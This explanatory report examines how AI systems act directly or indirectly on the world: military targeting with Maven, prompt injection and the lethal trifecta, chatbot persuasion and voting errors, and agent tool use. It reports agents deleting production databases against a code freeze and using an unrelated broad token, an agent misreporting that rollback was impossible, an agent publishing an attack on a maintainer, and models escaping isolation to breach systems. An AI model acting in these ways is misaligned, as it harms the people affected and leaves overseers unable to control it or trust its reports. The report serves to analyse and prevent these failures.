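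An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as an IRGC facility. In early 2026 diplomatic talks collapsed, and planners had only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets. The outdated entry went into Maven with the other target data. Maven then recommended the school as a target for day one, according to officials cited in NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*.

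People then reviewed it, reportedly several times. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all took part, and confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout. Some personnel apparently expected Maven to catch stale or inconsistent intelligence. US Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on it looked at Minab before the strike.

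According to Outlook India, Palantir denies that it was responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in it, and says there is no evidence that its software was to blame. This may describe the product correctly. But if users assumed the software was checking the data, and Palantir assumed the users were, then no one was checking it. Palantir has reportedly since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to reject the target.

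Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) described Claude's reported use in the opening strikes, which came after an order from President Trump to stop doing business with Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike (The Next Web, June 2026).

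The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, O'Connor reports. In October, officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. People familiar with the report said it had been nearly complete for months. Members of Congress have drafted provisions to force its release. The public accounts do not include what Maven displayed about the school, how long each reviewer spent on it, whether recent images were on the screen, or how many of Maven's other proposals reviewers rejected.

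Those details determine whether the strike counts as Maven's direct or indirect action. The reviewers presumably had the authority to take the school off the list. If they also had recent images and time to look at them, the action was indirect, and they missed a chance to stop it. If each reviewer had only a few minutes and a record that read "IRGC facility", they couldn't have known the target was a school, and the action was effectively direct.

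It's also uncertain whether AI changed the outcome. The false entry was in the database before Maven read it, and planners working from paper lists might have picked the same site. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after the CIA mistook the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. Reviewers missed the error because their databases still listed the embassy at its old address.

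### More care or only more speed

The case for targeting software begins with mistakes like that one. O'Connor recalls another from 1988, when an overwhelmed crew on the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged.

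Software could check those assumptions for every target on a list. It could examine the newest satellite image of each site and hold back any site where a wall or a playground has appeared since the date of its database entry. A tired analyst with 300 files might do this for only the first 40. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, says that AI tools help leaders "cut through the noise" and make smarter decisions, and that people make the final decision about what to attack.

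Critics reply that people approve targets without time to judge them. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review each target. Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, said in the institute's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that the faster tempo put commanders under greater pressure to create targets quickly.

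The time available for each target depends heavily on staffing. In a hypothetical case where planners have three days for 1,000 targets, one team working around the clock would have about four minutes per target. Twenty such teams would have nearly an hour and a half per target, which is enough time to examine a photograph. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows which case is closer to what happened in February.

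More reviewers don't necessarily help either. Suppose five people review each target, and each would catch four out of five misidentified sites. If they work from separate evidence, so that their errors are independent, all five will miss a misidentified site about once in 3,000 times. If they all rely on the same database entry, they tend to make the same mistake, and the chance that all five miss it could be as high as one in five. The officials' account of Minab fits the second pattern, since several kinds of specialist reviewed the target and none corrected the wrong classification.

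The two sides disagree mainly about what happens to the time that software saves. If a tool cuts the work on each target from three hours to one, planners can use the other two for checking, or they can strike three times as many targets. Feldstein says the military deploys these systems primarily to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and 13,000 strikes in a month are consistent with that. Software could plausibly make targeting more careful, but so far that is mostly a promise, since Palantir's reported checking functions came after Minab. On present evidence, the critics describe more accurately how the US used Maven in this war. Whether Maven caused more mistakes per strike than older methods is unknown, because nobody has published error rates for either.

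The FDA has already addressed part of this problem for medical software. Under its guidance, time pressure is a reason to doubt that a doctor can independently review the software's advice, and so to regulate the software more strictly. Directive 3000.09 has no such rule for target lists, although the officer may have less time than the doctor and has no patient to examine. A comparable rule could set a minimum review time per target, or require one reviewer to work from fresh images without seeing the database's label. Lewis says militaries have to assess the effects of their strikes afterwards to know whether their tools make things better or worse. He also says they rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

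## Retrieving and spreading information

An AI system needs information before it can recommend anything, and in the case of the school in Minab, the system reportedly had an outdated database entry. Retrieving information can do harm even before an operator acts on the result. Reading a record doesn't change it, but the request the system sends out and the text it brings in can each be harmful. Spreading information carries a further risk because a message is hard to take back once somebody has read it.

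### Why a search is an action

Suppose the assistant at the pumping station searches the web for help with pump 2. It could search only for "causes of bearing temperature of 95 °C", or it could add the town's name and the fact that pump 1 is away for repair. The longer query may get better results, but it also reveals to the search company, and anyone who can read its logs, that the town would lose its water if pump 2's bearing failed. If nobody at the station had a chance to refuse the query, the disclosure is direct action, even if the operator never reads the results.

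A search also uses capacity on somebody's computer. An engineer might look up ten sensor records in an hour, while an agent stuck in a loop can request thousands in a minute. If the station's alarm software uses the same database, those requests may delay its readings.

Retrieved text can also be dangerous. A language model receives the operator's request and the retrieved page as one sequence of text and cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions. Somebody who writes a web page, an email or a repair note can therefore include instructions that the model may follow, which is called prompt injection. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which people try to make a model break its own rules. He warns that developers who confuse the two tend to ignore prompt injection because they think the worst outcome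 is an embarrassing answer for which the model's vendor will take the blame.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison's "lethal trifecta" combines access to private data, exposure to content that an outsider could have written, and a way to send information out. Each capability is ordinary on its own, but together they let an outsider plant instructions that can make the system send them the private data. Schneier on Security's *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft* (2025), about a weakness in a note-taking app's agents, remarks that having all three is "basically the point of AI agents".

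An agent can send data out without email, simply by requesting a web page. The request sends the page's address to the server that hosts it, and the address can contain a password or a customer's name. A tool that only reads web pages can therefore both bring in untrusted content and send data out, which are two of the three capabilities. An agent with this tool has all three if it can also read a private file.

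In early 2026, the project behind Cline, an AI coding tool, was using an AI bot to sort problem reports from the public. According to AgentWiki's *lethal trifecta*, an attacker put hostile instructions in the title of a report, the bot followed them, and the attacker obtained the credentials for publishing Cline's software and released a malicious version. The bot's job was to read and sort reports, but it could also run commands and reach secret credentials. No person approved its actions before they took effect, so the theft was direct action by the bot, even though a human attacker had planned it.

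Text can also influence what an AI system retrieves even if it contains no hidden instructions. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a transit board in the Denver area who found that chatbots didn't recognise the race. To give the chatbots something to find, the candidate set up profiles for all the contenders, including opponents, on the election website Ballotpedia. This helped voters, but a candidate with worse motives could use the same method to place misleading claims.

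### Wrong answers about voting

When a chatbot answers a member of the public, nobody at the company that runs it reads the answer first. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported on a test that consultants ran for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, using seven chatbots and AI search tools, before the November midterms. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

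The results varied more by chatbot than by question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In one example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because the researchers had used its developer interface for part of the test. The nonprofit said it had compared that interface with the website and got similar results. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

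AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) reported that in early 2024, election officials and AI researchers judged more than half of the answers from five models to be inaccurate. The two figures come from different questions and graders, so comparing them doesn't measure how much chatbots have improved.

Under the working definition, an AI system acts directly when it gives a voter the wrong deadline. If the voter then misses the deadline, the system has usually caused that indirectly, because the voter could have checked the date on the state's website before relying on it. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because people ask chatbots to avoid searching official websites, and they can't tell from the answer that the date is wrong.

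Answers can also differ in emphasis from one person to the next. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026), Princeton researchers had 160 people in five states put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with the memory feature on and twice with it off. With memory on, answers leaned 0.10 standard deviations further towards the user's party. The slant was tiny, and only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate. The results are preliminary, but a test that uses fresh accounts would miss the effect.

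### How well AI persuades

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured deliberate persuasion in much larger experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Opinions moved by 8.3 percentage points when the researchers told models simply to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when they told models to use facts and evidence. Adapting the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

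The instruction to use facts reduced accuracy. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78% of the time under other instructions, but only 62% of the time when the researchers told it to provide information. The false claims probably didn't make it more persuasive, since telling a model to invent evidence had no such effect. Accuracy probably fell because a model that has to make many claims runs out of true ones.

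Chatbots had similar effects on voters. AFP's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that a chatbot moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale before the 2024 US election, and that chatbots moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by up to ten. About one in 25 US participants changed their stated vote, compared with one in ten in the other two countries. Political advertising usually shifts vote choice by less than one point, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025).

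A chatbot can also be more persuasive than professionals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. The AI's advantage seems to come from how many claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers restricted it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. In a separate experiment, the AI raised about 21p per person for charity from a £1 bonus, compared with 7p for professional fundraisers, after subtracting what people gave without any appeal. The fundraisers had to type, which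 is probably not how they usually work.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new decision to donate was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. But a campaign that wants a donation or a vote only needs the effect to last until the person acts.

How much an AI system changes people's opinions is also a poor guide to how much it changes their behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The instruction that changed opinions most was the least effective at getting signatures,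 and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with the cause. An AI system could therefore affect a campaign considerably without changing many people's opinions.

### Why the effects may be smaller outside experiments

In all these experiments, people had agreed to have a conversation, usually for money. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested a situation closer to everyday use. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups: an ordinary chatbot, the same chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation, or a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the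 policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into long political arguments. The result supports this for slow, hidden persuasion on a policy question. The chatbot could argue only when the topic arose, so its small effect may be due more to a lack of opportunity than to listeners' resistance. The result also has little bearing on messages that ask for one quick action, such as a payment.

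Campaigns that contact voters directly have the same difficulty getting people to talk. One US firm told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that it had sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations between voters and its AI agents, a rate of about 1.2%. Even if every conversation moved opinions by ten points, the average shift among everyone texted would be 0.12 points. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now. This is a fair challenge, though a change of a few tenths of a point in an election would be very hard to detect.

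Whether persuasion is direct action depends on what the listener can check. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Getting someone to donate is indirect action if the donor had a realistic chance to examine the reasons, and direct action if the donation depended on a falsehood the donor couldn't have uncovered. Many real conversations will fall in between. In the contest with the debaters, conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and a listener would have had to check one of the AI's claims roughly every 23 seconds. Listeners could barely tell when they were hearing falsehoods, with a correlation of 0.05 between the share of false claims and the feeling that the other side had made things up.

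### An agent publishes an attack

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a free charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires that a human understand any new code. The agent then researched Shambaugh's history and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post presented invented details as fact.

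The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later. The operator admitted telling the agent to blog often and answering its reports of comments on its work with messages like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, but left the agent running for six days afterwards. The agent's configuration file included instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down", but also not to be "an asshole". Shambaugh, the target of the attack, estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and posted it on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* gives a reason for caution, since much of the activity on a social network for AI agents had turned out to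 be human.

If the operator's account is true, publication was direct action, because nobody who could have stopped the post saw it first, but it was indirect if the operator approved the post. The harm to Shambaugh's reputation is mostly indirect because it depends on readers, who could compare the post with the public discussion of the code and reject it. That is little comfort to Shambaugh, who had no say at any stage.

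### Forecasts that change the outcome

Published information can affect the world even when it is accurate and nobody means to persuade. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A traffic forecast is a simple case. Let *p* be the forecast level of congestion on a main road, from 0 (empty) to 1 (standstill), and suppose that some drivers stay away when the forecast is bad, so that the actual level is

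congestion = 0.9 − 0.5*p*

| Forecast | Congestion that follows |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 |

A forecast *p* comes true only if *p* = 0.9 − 0.5*p*, which gives *p* = 0.6.

Most forecasters would not know the formula and would learn from experience. Suppose the road has a congestion level of 0.9 before anyone publishes forecasts. The forecaster predicts 0.9, drivers stay away and the level falls to 0.45. The forecaster then predicts 0.45, and the level rises to 0.675. If each forecast repeats the last result, the error halves every time and the forecasts settle at 0.6. But if drivers reacted more strongly, so that every extra 0.1 in the forecast cut congestion by 0.12, each retraining would increase the error.

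Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises once people respond to the predictions of a model with parameters θ. The model is performatively stable if no other parameters would give a lower average error on D(θ), meaning that its predictions are the best available for the world they have helped to create. Perdomo and colleagues also worked out when repeated retraining produces a stable model. Broadly, people's reactions must not be too strong, as in the traffic example.

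A stable forecast isn't necessarily good for anyone. In the example, an accurate forecast leaves congestion at 0.6, while a false forecast of total gridlock would reduce it to 0.4. The false forecast might benefit the town for a few days, until drivers stopped believing the forecasts. Now suppose the water utility publishes the chance *q* of a shortage this evening, residents respond by filling their baths, and the real chance becomes 0.1 + 0.8*q*. The only accurate forecast is 0.5, which makes a shortage five times as likely as the 0.1 chance if the utility had published nothing.

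There are therefore two ways to make predictions more accurate, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call learning and steering. A navigation company can learn how drivers behave or steer them into behaviour that is easier to predict, and its accuracy alone would not show which it had done. How far it can steer them depends on how many people follow its forecasts. A company that guides half the cars in town has a great deal of influence on traffic, while one with a dozen users has almost none.

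A useful warning can also look like a mistake, because acting on it can stop the predicted event from happening. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to strict public health measures, which then prevent the outbreak. At the pumping station, if operators always stop a pump when its bearing overheats, the records will contain many hot bearings and few failures. A model trained on those records could learn that hot bearings are safe. To prevent this, the records have to include what the operator did after each forecast.

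An AI system that publishes a forecast without review acts directly. The forecast's effect on traffic is indirect, because each driver can ignore it. But a resident who runs out of water because neighbours filled their baths in response to a forecast had no chance to opt out, and may never have seen the forecast.

### Controls on reading and sending

The simplest protection against theft is to limit what an agent can read. An assistant that diagnoses bearings needs the sensor log and the repair history, but not staff email or the passwords to the controllers. Its account should also have a limit on requests, so that a loop can't overload the database. Teaching slides from UT Austin recommend checking for all three of Willison's conditions before a task begins. If the task is to read untrusted material, the developer has to remove either the secrets or the network access. The slides also recommend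 fixed barriers like these over asking a person to approve each command, because tired people stop reading the prompts.

Researchers at Meta have proposed a similar rule. As AgentWiki describes it, an agent may have at most two of the three capabilities in one session, and must not run autonomously if it needs all three. The station could follow the rule by giving one agent access to the web and another access to the station's records. This separation fails if the first agent can pass free text to the second, because even a summary can contain a hostile instruction. It's safer to pass only a value that software can check, such as a part number from a fixed list. Even then, the rule mainly prevents data theft, and an agent with no private data can still follow a hostile instruction to send abuse to a thousand strangers.

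Limiting who an assistant can write to addresses that risk. The station's assistant might be allowed to send up to ten messages a day to four named contractors without approval, while a person would have to approve anything sent to a new address or to the public. Such an approval step would have given MJ Rathbun's operator a chance to stop the post.

People should also know when an AI wrote what they are reading, though this may do little to protect them from persuasion. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, although the uncertainty was wide enough to allow for a modest reduction. Disclosure is still useful for holding someone responsible if it names whoever runs the AI. Readers of the attack on Shambaugh knew that an AI agent had apparently written it, but not who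 was running the agent. CBS News reports that most US states don't require campaigns to tell voters when they are texting with an AI.

An instruction to be accurate seems to help more. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that models could raise or lower belief in a conspiracy theory, and that telling a model to provide only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote one. Later corrections also reversed the false beliefs, which is encouraging, but the researchers knew whom they had misled and could reach them again.

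Publishers often can't get a correction to everyone who saw the original. Ars Technica withdrew an article about the Shambaugh case after admitting that it contained quotes an AI had made up, but it couldn't ensure that people who had already read the article saw the correction. MJ Rathbun posted an apology but left the original attack online. A company whose chatbot gives out a wrong registration deadline can fix the next answer, but the people who got the wrong one have no reason to ask again. To warn them in time, the company needs a record of who received which answer. That record would be private data, so an agent that reads the open web should not have access to it.

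## Acting on computer systems and networks

If an AI system gives a voter the wrong registration deadline, the error does harm only if the voter relies on it, but a command to delete a database takes effect as soon as a computer accepts it. An operator's chance of preventing or undoing the damage depends mostly on decisions made before the agent started work, such as which passwords it can use and where the backups are kept.

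### One action, step by step

Suppose the disk on the pumping station's log server is nearly full, and the operator asks an agent to make room. The model reads a list of folders and proposes a tool call to the function "delete folder" with the value "logs/2023".

The application around the model checks the proposal against its rules. It might allow the agent to delete logs over two years old, refuse anything else, or hold the request until the operator approves it. If the request passes, the application sends it to the log server with a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. The server checks what the token permits and, if that includes deletion, deletes the folder. It has no information about why the agent requested the deletion or whether the operator agreed.

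The model then receives the result, such as "4,112 files deleted" or "permission denied". Trouble can start at this step because a model trained to finish tasks may respond to "permission denied" by proposing another route, such as using a different token that somebody left in a configuration file. An employee might ask a colleague for access instead.

An instruction in the prompt, such as "never delete anything without asking", makes a bad proposal less likely but can't block one, as checks by the application and the server can.

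### Narrow and general tools

The station could give its agent a tool that only sets the alarm temperature for one pump, to a value between 70 °C and 90 °C. Software can check every possible use of that tool. The station could instead give the agent a browser or a command line, which would let it do almost anything the logged-in account can do. Developers like general tools because one of them covers thousands of jobs that have no special tool.

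General tools are much harder to check. A command might run a script, so the application would have to work out what the script does. A mouse click might save a form or close an account, depending on what is on the screen. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, contrasts a tool for transferring cryptocurrency, whose risks are clear, with a browser, which can download a necessary file or malware. Stein expects reviewing each use to become arduous if general tools spread.

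A narrow tool can still be dangerous. A function that only deletes storage volumes could hardly be narrower.

### What can be undone

An organisation also needs to know what it would take to reverse each action.

| Action | How to undo it | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the alarm temperature for pump 2 | Set the old value again | A warning that should have sounded in between |
| Delete a customer database that has a separate backup | Restore the backup | Everything entered since the backup |
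| Delete the database and all its backups | Rebuild it from emails and paper | Whatever nobody else has a copy of |
| Email the customer list to the wrong address | Ask the recipient to delete it | Control over who has the list |
| Pay a supplier in cryptocurrency | Ask the supplier to send it back | The money, if the supplier refuses |

The same "delete database" command can be a nuisance or a catastrophe, depending on where the backups are. Whether an action can be reversed therefore depends on the whole installation, and nobody can determine it from the tool's description. An action can also become irreversible over time. If a station keeps backups for 30 days and an agent has been corrupting its calibration records for 40, no clean copy remains.

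Even an agent that rarely makes mistakes needs a way to undo them. If an agent makes 200 tool calls per working day and one call in 10,000 destroys something by mistake, it will make 50,000 calls in a year of 250 working days, and the organisation should expect about five such mistakes. The chance of a year without one is under 1%. A model that is ten times as reliable would still have about a 40% chance of at least one, so it's worth limiting the damage each mistake can do as well as using better models.

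### A census of agent tools

Stein, of the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, counted 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. They all use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI agents to other software. Developers packaged the tools in 19,388 small programs called MCP servers. One server might offer several tools for working with a calendar or a web browser.

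A language model sorted the tools into three classes. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse data or make plans, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file or a drone's course. To check its labels, fourteen people each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

| Class | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
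| Perception | Search for event tickets | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning | Work through a biomedical question | 13% | 3% |
| Action | Send cryptocurrency | 36% | 65% |

Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. (The UK AI Security Institute's shorter summary, *How are AI Agents used?*, gives 24% as the starting figure, but the paper gives 27% throughout.) Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Tools that control a browser or a whole computer account for much of the rise. General-purpose tools, which are the hardest to check, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads were of tools that can act.

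Most of this activity is still in software and IT, which account for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Most action tools support jobs with medium stakes, such as administering computer systems, and tools for high-stakes jobs tend to handle the safer parts. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions. The main exception is finance, where the number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

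Downloads are a rough measure of use. A developer whose agent starts on a fresh virtual machine every morning might download the same server 30 times a month, while an agent installed once that calls the server's tools 10,000 times counts as one download. The figures leave out servers that run remotely and connectors built in by chatbot companies. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download records, and had to assume that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server. The sample also leans towards developers, since IT tools make up 90% of downloads but about 80% of use on Smithery, a registry that counts uses of remote servers too. The trend towards action is probably real, given its size, but "65% of use" overstates what the data show. Stein suggests that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

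An action tool does not always produce direct action, since a person may review and approve every payment an agent makes. Stein similarly argues that an agent's autonomy depends on how someone has configured it, not on which tools it has.

A later count found far more tools but little complete automation. *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, covers 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers, which its researchers collected in May. They found that only 2.6% of the tools could carry out an entire task from a US government database of occupations. Many of the rest do a small piece of a task, such as updating one field in a record. The figure measures what developers have built. It isn't an upper limit on what agents can do, because an agent can combine many small tools, and one that can write and run code may not need a published tool at all.

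### What developers disclose about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. These are finished products, unlike the tools covered by the census. The index rates their autonomy on a five-level scale, separate from the ten levels of automation. At level 1 the user directs the work and makes the decisions, and at level 5 the agent runs by itself while the user observes.

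| Type of agent | Number | Usual autonomy | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | Levels 1 to 3 | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | Levels 4 to 5 | 60% |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | Levels 1 to 2 during design, often 3 to 5 in use | 66% |

An employee sets up a business agent's triggers and rules, and the agent then runs whenever an email arrives or a record changes, so its level of autonomy differs between setup and use. Some browser agents give users no easy way to intervene between making a request and getting the result.

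Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself. Most of the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a developer can point to the model's own safety tests. But those tests can't establish what the model will do with a particular company's tools and passwords.

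A developer with a blank entry may still have done testing, since the index uses only public information and only four developers sent substantive comments, but customers can't check. The index is also nearly a year old, and products have changed since.

Some of the gaps concern basic controls. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the agents, but none for four that run autonomously. On some business platforms, the only option is to stop every agent at once. If the pumping station used such a platform, stopping an agent that was deleting the wrong logs could also stop the one that monitors the tank.

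Agents that act on personal accounts have since become a mass-market product. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Meta says that its rival agent, Muse, asks permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something. Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* adds that Muse's default setting prompts for only some actions. It also reports that when a Dot starts research on its own initiative, the research is read-only until a later action passes the usual permission checks. Separating reading from acting in this way is sensible, though a search can disclose private information without changing anything.

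### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, which barred changes to the live system, and had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). This was direct action, because no person saw the command before it ran.

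The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function would not work in this case, but he recovered the data manually. SaaStr, the business community that Lemkin founded, explains that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he could have lost the data permanently. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", which newspapers repeated widely. A language model can produce such an explanation without any record of what caused the command, so the explanation is poor evidence about the cause.

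The freeze had existed only as an instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent in development should never have been able to delete production data, and announced automatic separation of the development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to a development database, while the published app uses another.

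A worse case followed at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a problem with its credentials while working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, it then used a token created for a limited purpose that gave broad powers over the company's account with Railway, a cloud provider. With one call, the agent deleted a storage volume that also held the backups. Railway did not ask for confirmation.

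Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that an AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database in nine seconds, and that some rental companies then could not find records of customers who had come to collect their cars. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* says that PocketOS recovered its data two days later, but Techzine says that it could not fully recover the most recent months.

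Both agents issued a destructive command that nobody had asked for. PocketOS's loss was worse because of where its backups were stored, which had nothing to do with AI. A careless employee with the same token could have done the same damage, and the company would still have needed a separate copy. But the employee would probably have noticed the word "delete" and might have hesitated, whereas an agent can go from an error message to a deletion in seconds. Such accidents continue. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season.

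### An espionage campaign with few human decisions

The operator and the people who would be harmed by an accident usually both want to prevent it, so giving the operator more control helps both. This doesn't hold for attacks, where the operator intends the damage.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. Attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They succeeded in a small number of cases and stole data. Anthropic has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the attackers. It banned the accounts over ten days and notified the affected organisations.

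Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. People chose the targets and approved the move from gathering information to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials and the final selection of data to take. They made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. In one of Anthropic's examples, people spent two to ten minutes reviewing work that had taken the AI one to four hours.

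So the attackers were in the loop at the points that mattered most to them. This did not protect the victims, because an approval step protects only the interests of whoever can refuse. Under the working definition, the AI acted indirectly when it carried out an intrusion that an attacker had examined and approved, and directly in the many steps between approvals, though the distinction would matter little to a bank that lost its data.

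The percentages measure the amount of work and are a poor guide to its importance. A person who spends five minutes choosing a target contributes almost nothing by that measure, even though the attack could not happen without that choice. The figures also come only from Anthropic, which inferred them partly from the pattern and speed of requests to its own model and could not see what the attackers did elsewhere. Still, at the peak the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second, and that speed is hard to explain unless the AI was doing much of the work.

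The AI also overstated its results. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the attackers had to check its claims. In 2025 Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In July 2026, however, models that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards escaped their isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform, without human direction, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). The intrusion took place from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity until 19 July.

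### Automated defence and the wrong block

Defenders can use the same speed, and Anthropic recommends that security teams experiment with AI for detecting threats, finding weaknesses and responding to incidents. Detection works much like the alarms on a pump. Software scores how suspicious logins, network traffic or commands look. It can then alert an analyst or act by itself, for instance by disabling an account, disconnecting a computer or blocking an internet address.

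Automatic action is faster than waiting for a person. If an attacker makes two requests per second and an analyst needs five minutes to read an alert, 600 requests go through before the analyst does anything. But the software will sometimes block the wrong person. An organisation has to weigh these mistakes against the delay, and Anthropic's report gives no figures on how often they happen or what they cost.

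Let *p* be the probability that the suspicious activity is an attack, *D* the damage an attacker would do before a person could respond, and *B* the cost of blocking a legitimate user. If an automatic block reliably prevents the damage, it is worthwhile on average when *pD* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently when

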